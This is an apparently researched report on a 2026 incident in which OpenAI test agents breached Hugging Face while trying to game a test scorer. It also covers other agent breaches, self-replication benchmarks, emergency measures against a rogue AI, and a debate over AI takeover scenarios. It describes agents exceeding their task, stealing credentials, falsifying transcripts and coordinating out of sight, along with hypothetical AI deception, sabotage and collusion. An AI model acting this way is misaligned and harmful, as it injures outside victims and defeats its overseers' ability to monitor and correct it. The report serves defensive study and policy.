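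Hugging Face then had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions to work out what the agents had done. Its staff first gave the log to leading commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers. They finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. Hugging Face recommends that other defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

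Nvidia and other companies have cited this episode as a reason not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that open access might help attackers more than defenders in some cases, and that testing before release should settle the question. The episode supports the narrower claim that incident responders need a capable model that will not refuse them. Approved access to a closed model would also meet that need, but it would not keep the evidence private. A reckless developer's model probably wouldn't refuse either, but a victim who used it through the developer's servers might be sending the evidence to the company whose agents had carried out the attack.

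### How OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it didn't know which model had carried it out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

On July 19 OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents attacking OpenAI's own internal systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account outside OpenAI. They told Hugging Face, which confirmed on July 20 that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the connection on July 21.

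| Step | Who took it | If OpenAI had refused to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the intrusion | Hugging Face | No change |
| Shutting the agents out | Hugging Face | No change |
| Warning the public, July 16 | Hugging Face | No change |
| Identifying the source, July 20 | Both companies | Slower, and perhaps never certain |
| Stopping the test and the research model, July 19–25 | OpenAI | Would not have happened |
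| Explaining what the agents wanted, August 26 | OpenAI, METR and Redwood | Would not have happened |

Hugging Face might eventually have identified OpenAI from the server name, but a name in a log doesn't prove who was responsible, because an attacker can pass through other people's computers, as these agents did. The matching credentials made the case much stronger, and only OpenAI could search its own files for them.

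The intrusion into Hugging Face had ended six days before OpenAI stopped the test, so OpenAI's containment could protect only any later targets. By July 19 the agents had administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure and had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. With more time, they might have been able to interfere with that tool.

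OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, on-call staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test could continue. On July 5, they found that agents had taken control of the shared service, so they shut it down and rebuilt it. The hacking tests resumed two days later. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not yet understand that the agents were working together.

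Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, later discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and begun sending unusual files to the site on May 13. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that other researchers agreed this looked like a search for a way in, though there is no evidence that it succeeded. OpenAI had already disclosed that the agents used a stolen credential that day to look for a biology file. It privately told Hugging Face about the rest of that day's activity after Wiedermann-Moeller flagged it.

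OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of the reasoning that agents write down as they work. It estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This monitoring is probably the most useful single measure in the case, but outsiders can't use it because they can't see the reasoning. A company with no safety staff might also have nobody to respond to the alert.

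### What the agents were trying to do

Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI describes the attack in a similar way. Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion, that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had better evidence than Hugging Face did, because they could read the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Their explanation has three steps:

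1. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags. They no longer needed to steal the answers.
2. They believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a correct flag if they had not obtained it through the intended flaw.
3. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer or alter the records it would read. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search.

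The agents were wrong about the second step. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never added this check to the scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. The agents were misaligned in that sense, but their goal was a passing score. They collected credentials and administrator access, which a system trying to seize power would also want, but used them to look for ways to pass. The attack is therefore strong evidence that unintended behavior can harm outsiders, but weak evidence about whether AI systems will try to take control.

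The attack shows that an AI system can become dangerous without a grand ambition. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside the scope of their task and joined anyway. OpenAI found that the research model's training had sometimes rewarded similar behavior. In one exercise, an agent asked to recreate a program got into the place where the original was stored and copied it, and the training process scored this as a success. OpenAI also found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test when given the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, but a reckless developer could leave those out.

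The investigation could establish only so much. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the time period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also had to rely on AI agents to analyze most of the material, and they say these agents are often unreliable.

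The agents' motive also makes Hugging Face's success less reassuring, because a system that mainly aimed to stay hidden from people would probably have been harder to catch. These agents worked hard to deceive the scorer, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. At Hugging Face they did encrypt much of what they sent, and investigators had to separate real damage from decoys.

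### Three other cases from 2026

In a 122-run test by Britain's AISI, an outside maintainer rejected malicious code from an AI agent. The maintainer treated the code as a careful maintainer treats any stranger's contribution, and this defense required nothing from the model's developer.

The other two cases depended much more on disclosure. Anthropic announced on July 30 that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. The breaches dated back to April. One of the models published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems.

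In June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government was not told until September. The three-month gap suggests that nobody there had noticed the access, or at least understood what it was. Reading a file is harder to notice than breaking a service or changing data, so a victim may never find out unless someone checks the access records.

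These cases are too few and too different to show how often each defense works, and they include only incidents that somebody reported. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had published them. Two people familiar with an incident involving RubyGems, a library of code for the Ruby language, said that OpenAI's employees realized their agents were responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found the activity.

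### Removing the developer's cooperation

Suppose a reckless developer had been responsible in each case, one that didn't stop its agents, tell the victims or pause its work to find out what went wrong.

| Case | Protection that remains | What is lost | Outside measure that would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The company's own detection and containment | A confirmed source and an end to further attempts | Incident reports that investigators can compare |
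| AISI's test | The maintainer's review | Early access for testers and an end to further attempts | Paid reviewers for important projects |
| Anthropic's three breaches | The victims' own monitoring | Anthropic's disclosure | Logging, and a delay before new packages install automatically |
| Medicare files | Access records, if someone reads them | Notice to the government | Automatic checks for unusual access to private files |

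Logging comes first because the other measures depend on it. An organisation that doesn't record who opened a file can't report the access later. The records also have to be kept where an intruder can't change them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined, making it look as if they had run a different command. The changes were small, and OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Still, agents that will falsify a transcript to pass a test might also falsify a victim's log. Keeping the log on a separate computer that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit old ones would make this much harder.

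The victim's own logs may not be enough to reconstruct an attack. Hugging Face relied partly on records it recovered from an outside computer that the agents had used as a base. Companies that rent out computers would therefore need to keep similar records and preserve them after an attack. Because detailed logs reduce ordinary customers' privacy, access to them should require a specific incident.

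Incident reports let investigators connect attacks that seem unrelated. Suppose a reckless developer's agents broke into 100 organisations, the developer told none of them, and each had an independent 3% chance of noticing. Each would almost certainly miss the intrusion, but the chance that at least one would notice is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. If that organisation had to report the technical details to a central body, the body could warn the other 99, which could then search their logs for the same account or server.

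Hugging Face's public notice on July 16, within days of the attack, shows some of the benefit of prompt disclosure. When OpenAI's investigators found the stolen credentials on July 20, they knew there was an incident to compare them with. If Hugging Face had stayed silent for three months, as in the Medicare case, the credentials would have been much harder to interpret. A reporting rule should therefore require reports within days. It should also apply to victims and hosting companies as well as developers, because if it covered only developers, a reckless one could defeat it by keeping quiet.

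A duty on developers to report what their agents did would still be useful if it had penalties. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. That law mostly covers intentional access, and it is unclear whose intent counts when agents act on their own. A reporting duty would avoid this problem, since prosecutors would only have to show that the company knew what its agents had done and did not report it. It would also give employees of a reckless developer a specific violation to report to the authorities.

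Human review of contributed code is the measure that depends least on the developer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face proposed a change to one of its private programs, and the change was never merged. But reviewers will miss some malicious changes if agents submit enough of them. If agents submitted 100 and reviewers caught 95%, five would get through. Review also covers only contributions to existing projects. PyPI lets people publish new packages without prior approval, so no one would have reviewed the package from Anthropic's test unless they chose to inspect it before installing it.

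METR wants independent investigators to examine serious cases of agent misbehavior. According to The Decoder, they would establish which models were involved, what safeguards were running, whether the agents deceived people and whether particular training had encouraged the behavior. A full investigation could take weeks or months. If the developer were reckless, outsiders could answer almost none of these questions without a law giving them access to its models and records. They would need that access quickly, before the company could delete anything.

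Even with these measures, the agents would still be running. Hugging Face could lock them out of its own network, but only OpenAI could shut them down, and it did so within days of finding out. If the developer refused, a government could order it to stop or cut off the data center where the agents ran. Those options work only as long as the agents run on computers that someone can find and turn off.

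## Emergency measures against an AI that has spread across the internet

Emergency planners also consider what would happen if copies of a misaligned system were running on many computers with different owners in different countries, which would be harder to deal with than the attack on Hugging Face. No single owner could switch the system off, and any surviving copy could make more. Even a developer that wanted to help could not end the emergency alone.

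Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centers at once, as an article in Vox points out, but their developers know where those data centers are.

### How well AI models can copy themselves

To spread, an AI system must obtain its own parameters and computers powerful enough to run them, and stay on those computers unnoticed. The UK AI Security Institute tests these skills with a set of tasks named RepliBench. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 states that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the tests, and that by the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

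The tests take place in controlled settings and simplify the real tasks. Models did best at early steps, such as getting money and renting computers from a cloud provider. They struggled to copy themselves onto the new computers and keep their access. AISI therefore thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world at that time, and it had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself unprompted.

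A real system would have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. But five separate attempts would raise its chance of succeeding at least once to about 50%, so a low success rate per attempt offers much less protection if nobody notices the failures.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could break into a vulnerable computer and start a working copy of a model there. The success rate rose from 6% with Anthropic's Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, and from 0% with OpenAI's GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. A successful copy could then attack another computer on its own.

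Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were copying Qwen, an open-weight model, rather than themselves. A closed model would first have to steal its own parameters, unless a reckless developer had published them. One small Qwen model copied itself in 33% of attempts using a single data-center chip, so at least some models can spread without a large data center. But the test computers all had flaws that the agents could exploit, and the results don't show how often real computers have such flaws or how quickly their owners would react.

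Making a few copies is also much easier than building up a dangerous amount of computing power. In 2024, METR concluded that authorities would probably find it impractical to locate and shut down hidden groups of computers run by AI agents with expert hacking skills. Its researchers disagreed about whether less capable agents would ever reach a dangerous scale, which they put at the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

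### Three ways to attack a rogue AI everywhere at once

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three measures the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. Vermeer assumes that the AI is spreading around the world and about to cause a catastrophe, which would justify considering even very destructive measures.

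A nuclear explosion in space creates a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which causes sudden high voltages in wires on the ground. At the pulse's peak strength, a wire one centimeter long picks up about 500 volts, which can permanently damage small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce this tenfold, and large data centers may also be well shielded. Longer wires pick up more energy, so the pulse might do more harm to the power grid than to the AI's computers. This could deprive both the AI and people of electricity.

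Each nuclear explosion produces a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers would probably mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be viable. If the authorities know which data centers the AI is using, they can cut the power there with far less damage.

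**A global internet shutdown.** This would aim to stop the AI from spreading and keep its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three methods:

1. Stop the routing of traffic. Networks constantly tell each other which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew these announcements, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of those companies are probably outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the change.
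2. Shut down the domain name system, which turns a website's name into a numerical address. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Vermeer finds this the more tractable method. However, many computers keep local copies of the directory, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.
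3. Disconnect the physical links. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, where networks meet, and some key groups of undersea cables would disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private links.

None of these methods would remove the AI from a computer. People would have to do that afterwards and coordinate the work without the internet. Meanwhile, the shutdown would disrupt banks, emergency services and the control systems of power and water plants, and a long one could kill many people.

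**Specialized AI tools.** One kind, which Vermeer's colleague Edward Geist calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Another, hunter/killer AI, would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, but they are still highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI might need so much independence to beat an adaptable opponent that people could lose control of it as well. A built-in off switch would reduce that danger, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

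An AI built to hunt the rogue AI would have an important advantage in computing power, because its makers could give it whole data centers while the rogue AI would have to steal what it used. This advantage would matter even more if the rogue AI came from a reckless developer with the best models, since defenders would have to build the hunter from a weaker model. The advantage would shrink if the rogue AI still controlled the developer's data centers.

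Vermeer suggests starting with AI tools, then shutting down the internet to limit further spread, and using a pulse only as a last resort. The order matters because a hunter that travels over the internet can't reach new machines once the internet is down. He doubts that even all three together would be enough, and concludes that prevention is paramount. When the leading developer will not restrain itself, people outside the company have little control over prevention, so they have more reason to prepare measures less destructive than these.

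### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also tested how American officials might decide what to do. *Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025. The participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Seventeen of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

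In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, investigators have confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their goals are unknown.

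Identifying the attacker became the central problem because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China had launched the attack, participants considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. Mobilizing against China would make that help very hard to get, but waiting for certainty would give the AI time to spread.

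A reckless developer would make attribution harder. Even with OpenAI's cooperation, it took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to discover whose agents were responsible. Investigators who captured a copy of a closed model might need the developer's files to identify it. After identifying the model, they would still have to determine whether a state or a criminal group had given it instructions.

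Participants therefore looked for no-regret responses, which make sense whoever the attacker is. They proposed strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also asked for several things that they did not have:

- a way to shut down particular machines instead of all of them, and a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure
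- experts who could quickly analyze an unfamiliar AI model
- backup systems for finance, food and health care
- communications that would still be trustworthy if the AI had compromised the phone network
- a back channel to China, set up before the crisis
- rules of engagement for fighting an AI

Some of them wanted to ask the public to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

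Many participants thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second turn. The exercise is weak evidence for that conclusion, because its designers assumed from the start that the agents were already everywhere. It is better evidence about how decisions might go wrong in the first week, when officials have to act without knowing who attacked them. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes later sessions on related scenarios in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials.

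### Preparations that make milder measures possible

Vermeer expects that countries that had coordinated in advance could respond locally, regionally and nationally, causing less damage than a single global action would. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes emergencies in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Because the second kind is possible, he argues for immediate investment in resilience to limit what the AI can attack.

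The milder measures can work in combination even if none of them stops every copy. Suppose each copy of the AI starts three more before someone finds and removes it. If separating networks blocks half of the new copies, and better security on the remaining networks blocks half of the rest, each copy starts an average of 0.75 others. The number of copies then shrinks, as an outbreak does when its reproduction number is below one. But this works only if people keep finding and removing copies. An AI can also change its methods or leave a copy dormant until people stop looking, which makes it harder to eliminate than most viruses.

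**Separable networks.** If a city can disconnect its hospitals, power stations and water plants from the internet and keep them running, it has less need for a global shutdown. Operators first have to find out what depends on an outside connection. For example, a hospital's staff might log in through a distant cloud service, so disconnecting the hospital would lock them out of patients' records. A planned disconnection on a quiet day would reveal such dependencies safely.

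**Manual operation.** Essential services also need staff who can run them without the usual software, for example by opening valves manually or dispatching ambulances by radio. These staff need printed instructions and regular practice. Some machines have no manual controls, and participants in the RAND exercise discussed adding them, along with shutdown switches. Several thought the switches would have to be physical, since an AI that controlled a machine's software could ignore a remote command. A remote switch would also give intruders a new way to shut down hospital equipment.

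**Offline backups.** An intruder can delete or alter any backup it can reach over a network. Offline backups are safer, but restoring one made after the AI got in might restore the AI as well. Organisations therefore need copies from several dates, and clean computers to restore them to. They should also practise restoring them, because a hospital that takes three weeks to restore its records will have to rely on manual procedures during that time.

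**Customer checks by cloud providers.** An AI that can't rent computers has to steal them, which is riskier. Cloud companies can confirm who their large customers are and watch for unusual use. AISI's tests included passing the identity checks of financial services, so a check a model can complete online may not be enough. For large orders, a provider could require a meeting with a representative of a registered company. As with DNA orders, a few careless providers would undo much of the benefit. Customer checks also don't cover computers that the AI has broken into or that its developer owns.

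A utility can disconnect its own network, but someone needs agreed legal authority to turn off another company's data center. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, notes that California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents, but that the US has no federal plan for responding when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The listing gives officials a reason to plan, though it doesn't show that they know what to do.

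Officials also need to agree beforehand on how much evidence justifies each measure. A simple rule compares costs:

minimum probability of a real threat = cost of acting ÷ harm prevented if the threat is real

Suppose that isolating a group of data centers would cost $50 million and prevent $10 billion of damage if a rogue AI were there. Isolating them would be worthwhile if the chance of that were above 0.5%. A national internet shutdown that cost $8 billion to prevent the same damage would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 80%. These illustrative figures show why milder measures help with the attribution problem, because officials can use them early, while still unsure what is happening.

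Agreements between countries can also save time. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends ready-made protocols that international organisations can activate without waiting for states to reach a consensus. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

### RAND's AGI Rideout strategy

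A country may also need to withstand a rival's AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that countries may race recklessly toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) if they expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. AGI usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person. The paper's strategy borrows from the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that falling behind temporarily would not be a disaster.

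The strategy does not try to win the race or slow it down, so a government could pursue it even if the leading developer refused to cooperate. It might also weaken one of that developer's best arguments for moving fast, that the country must not come second. But Frelinger and Mueller are mainly concerned with conflict between states, and the strategy could make a rogue AI harder to stop, because data centers built to survive an attack are also harder to shut down. A government that pays for tougher data centers should therefore insist on a reliable way to turn them off from inside the building.

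### What outsiders can do without the developer

The preparations differ in how much they depend on a government.

| Measure | What outsiders can do | What needs a government |
|---|---|---|
| Separable networks and manual operation | Utilities and hospitals can prepare their own sites | Money for small operators and rules for unwilling ones |
| Offline backups | Any organisation can make and test them | Very little |
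| Cloud customer checks | Providers can start voluntarily | A law that covers the most careless providers |
| Analysis of a rogue model | Researchers can practice on open-weight models | Access to a reckless developer's models and records |
| Shutting down someone else's data center | Experts can draft plans and run exercises | The legal order and its enforcement |
| Cooperation with rival countries | Experts can hold informal talks | Official channels and commitments |

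Backups and manual operation are the best place for outsiders to start. They also help after a storm or an ordinary ransomware attack, so the money isn't wasted if no AI ever spreads across the internet. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also identifies ways for individuals, companies, infrastructure operators and local governments to build resilience, as well as policies for national governments.

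These measures mostly give people more time to respond. A hospital that can treat patients without a network will save lives during an emergency, but it will not remove the AI from other computers. The extra time is often enough against human attackers, because the police can pursue them. A misaligned AI could use that time to acquire more computers, and people disagree about whether a superintelligent one could be stopped at all.

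Such an emergency would probably start in the developer's own data center, where outsiders have the least influence. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, urge governments to strengthen the security around a model's parameters. A reckless developer might neglect that security, and only a government could force it to do better. The best time to use that power is before the first copy gets out, when a single order to one company could still stop the system.

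## The dispute over whether a defended world could stop a misaligned superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one, so people who disagree about whether defenses could stop it have to argue from scenarios. The most detailed exchange took place in July 2025 between Vitalik Buterin and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Buterin's essay criticized a scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, and it also contains Buterin's estimate of an 18-fold cut in disease transmission.

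### The ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes, month by month, how superhuman AI might arrive. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. At publication, its writers considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, a model that is better at AI research than any human and thinks about 50 times faster. In training, OpenBrain mostly rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks and could check its honesty only in a narrow range of cases, so the model learned to look honest. Its goals are to keep doing research and gaining influence, regardless of what humans want.

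OpenBrain's safety researchers gather evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, and someone leaks their memo to the New York Times. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. A committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. The older models that monitor Agent-5 are either too weak to follow its work or colluding with it.

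Buterin quotes the passage in which Consensus-1, an AI that now controls the world, kills humanity. It spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. By mid-2030 the remaining humans are in its way, so it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them silently infect almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors. In a second ending, OpenBrain slows down and humans stay in control.

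OpenBrain has safety staff, so it isn't quite a reckless developer. But its leaders overrule them, and the outside world ends up with little more protection than it would have if the developer were reckless. The main difference is the leaked memo, which nobody at a company without safety staff would have written.

### Buterin's reply

Buterin expects superhuman AI later than 2027, but he leaves timing aside and objects that the story gives one side nearly all the benefits of progress. In the story, there are cures for cancer and aging by 2029, yet in 2030 people have no better protection against a virus than they do now. If the strongest AI can cover the world with factories by then, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

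The reply applies d/acc, a program Buterin has promoted since 2023. It calls for speeding up defensive and decentralizing technologies ahead of offensive ones. Constant genetic sequencing, for example, would make it hard for a virus to infect the world unnoticed, even if the attacker combined several germs and chemicals that were harmless separately. Given the medical progress in the story, Buterin would also expect people to have a wearable device that makes and injects protection against a new infection. He prefers defenses that make each target harder to harm over surveillance systems that hunt for attackers, because a powerful AI could take over a surveillance system.

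He doesn't claim that people would win cleanly, and he says that a full biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. The defenses also depend on three preconditions:

1. Local authorities run physical security, and Consensus-1 doesn't control all of them. Buterin thinks this could go either way. Governments might all come to depend on one supplier, such as the data company Palantir, or they might choose systems that combine local development with open-source technology.
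2. Consensus-1 can't hack every country's or city's defenses and disable them at once. Buterin expects software security to favor defenders eventually, because developers will use AI to find bugs before they release their code. He thinks some bugs will remain in unimportant software, and in programs whose purpose is hard to specify, but not in the software that keeps people alive.
3. Consensus-1 doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to build defenses. Buterin suggests a less centralized internet, and personal AI systems that run on people's own devices and warn them of manipulation. In a short crisis, it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and other direct decision-makers to have such a system.

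Buterin supports the second precondition partly with thin evidence, a trend in bugs per thousand lines of code that he took from an AI-written survey. His better argument is that if millions of copies of a superintelligence can't write secure code for critical systems, superintelligence is much less powerful than the scenario assumes. But this argument applies to defenders only if they have a superintelligence too.

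### Whether defenders would have a comparable AI

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular attack, including a biological one, but doubts that such a rival would exist. He expects the leading companies to absorb their competitors, partner with them or drive them out of business during 2028. The new medicines would then also come from misaligned systems.

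He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would also need an AI it could trust, and he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to take more than three months. Buterin's personal AI systems would also have to be trustworthy, and in the ending where humanity dies, nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone.

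Tom Davidson, who researches rapid AI progress, replied in the comments that a six-month lead matters less than Kokotajlo thinks, because both a takeover and the spread of physical infrastructure would take years. If so, one company with a trustworthy AI could help a lot even if all the others failed, and merging every company into a single national project would be a mistake.

Davidson's point helps more against some attacks than others. An AI that needs factories and a robot army gives a slower rival time to catch up. A virus needs only a laboratory and then spreads by itself, while defenders have to install filters in most buildings to stop it. A six-month lead could therefore still let a biological attack succeed unless much of the equipment was already in place.

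Kokotajlo also accepts that Buterin's preconditions could prevent a sudden and total defeat, but he argues that a country could survive the first strike and still lose the war. In his example, France could have a power grid that no AI can hack and still lose to an army of robots built in the United States and China. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, suggested giving different military units AI systems from different companies. Kokotajlo thinks the United States could do this but wouldn't, because it would slow the race with China and American leaders would already trust OpenBrain's system.

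Kokotajlo shares Buterin's worry about building one dominant AI and his view that blanket opposition to open-weight models has become riskier. But he disagrees with Buterin's emphasis on making targets harder to harm. He points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since giving everyone body armor isn't feasible. With superintelligence, he thinks the priority is to ensure that the most powerful system at any time is trustworthy. Defenders can't do that when a reckless developer leads, so they are left with Buterin's approach whether or not it is the better one.

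### Whether the AI would quietly neglect the defenses that matter

In *AI 2027*, the best researchers available to develop the new defenses are the misaligned AI systems. Kokotajlo expects such a system to fund many defensive projects in public and leave out only those that would hinder it.

He doesn't think people would draw the right conclusion, and offers OpenAI as an analogy. He argues that if its leaders cared a lot about preventing concentrated power, they would be developing better rules for governing their own company and lobbying to make those rules mandatory. They weren't doing that, but people disagree about whether they should, so nobody treated the omission as proof of bad intent.

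Davidson proposed a way to test whether the model was sabotaging work on defenses. OpenBrain's employees don't want to die, so they could ask the model for the 50 most promising defenses and ask human experts for 50 of their own. If the experts had an excellent idea that the model had missed, this would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the model to stop. An AI that neglected defenses would therefore risk exposing itself. But Davidson thought OpenBrain was unlikely to make the effort, and he was unsure how much it would help.

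Kokotajlo answered that people would not agree on what a missing idea meant. Finnveden thought this depended on how many of them were suspicious. A few nonprofits can't force OpenAI to change course, but the government and most of civil society together probably could. He thought a united OpenBrain would have similar power over its AI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company that distrusts its model, but in his story the leaders trust it and only some junior employees are afraid.

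Nobody inside a reckless developer would run Davidson's test. Outsiders with access to the model could do half of it by comparing the model's list of defensive projects with lists from experts and rival models. They couldn't retrain the model, but they could fund the projects missing from its list, which are worth building whether or not the model left them out on purpose. The test matters mainly for defenses that nobody has invented. People already know how to make respirators, air filters and offline backups, so an AI can't withhold that knowledge, though it could advise against buying them.

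### Whether rival AI systems would side with people

Finnveden warns that if several companies keep pace with one another and all their systems are misaligned, the systems will probably be able and willing to cooperate, overthrow humanity and divide what they gain.

Another commenter doubted this, suggesting that instead of splitting everything three ways, one AI might offer to help humans defeat the other two in return for, say, 80% of all future resources. Thane Ruthenis, also in the comments, objected that people couldn't enforce such a bargain. If they asked the AI for tools to verify that it would keep its word, it could supply tools with flaws they wouldn't find.

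Davidson thinks people have some advantages over other AI systems as partners for an AI. People have courts and laws that they intend to keep, whereas AI systems that have agreed to break the law have less reason to trust one another, and any one of them could expose the rest. Finnveden considers it unlikely that people would credibly offer an AI a large share of the future. He also expects that, once AI systems passed some level of ability, people couldn't judge which one was telling the truth about the others. Davidson concedes that AI systems would eventually become competent enough to make useful deals and that humans might not, but he notes that an offer needs the agreement of only a few people.

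Kokotajlo challenged both Buterin and Davidson to write their own scenarios. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a later scenario from people working with his group, describes a closer race, in which OpenBrain begins 2027 only one month ahead of two American competitors. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy and allies with China's leading AI. After the shutdown, it publishes its parameters and persuades more than a dozen governments to run it.

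One American company has a trustworthy system, Elara-3, and far more computing power. The two misaligned systems estimate they have a 10% chance of taking over the world and expect Elara-3 to outpace them if they wait, so they offer to leave Earth alone in exchange for most of space. Under the final deal, they get 75% of space, and Elara-3 manages the other 25% for the United States and its allies.

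Humanity survives in this story because it has a trustworthy rival system, as Buterin hoped, and the misaligned systems cooperate, as Finnveden feared. The story is weak evidence for either view, since the writer worked closely with Kokotajlo's team and kept many of the original assumptions. The deal could also have collapsed into a world war, and the writer says he chose the branch where it holds largely because it was easier to model.

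### Attacks nobody has imagined and defenses nobody builds

Buterin argues that biological attack, hacking and persuasion could each fail. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objects to assessing attacks one by one, arguing that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any people can think of. He also doubts that more AI companies would mean more variety, because even hundreds of them might train similar systems using similar methods and data.

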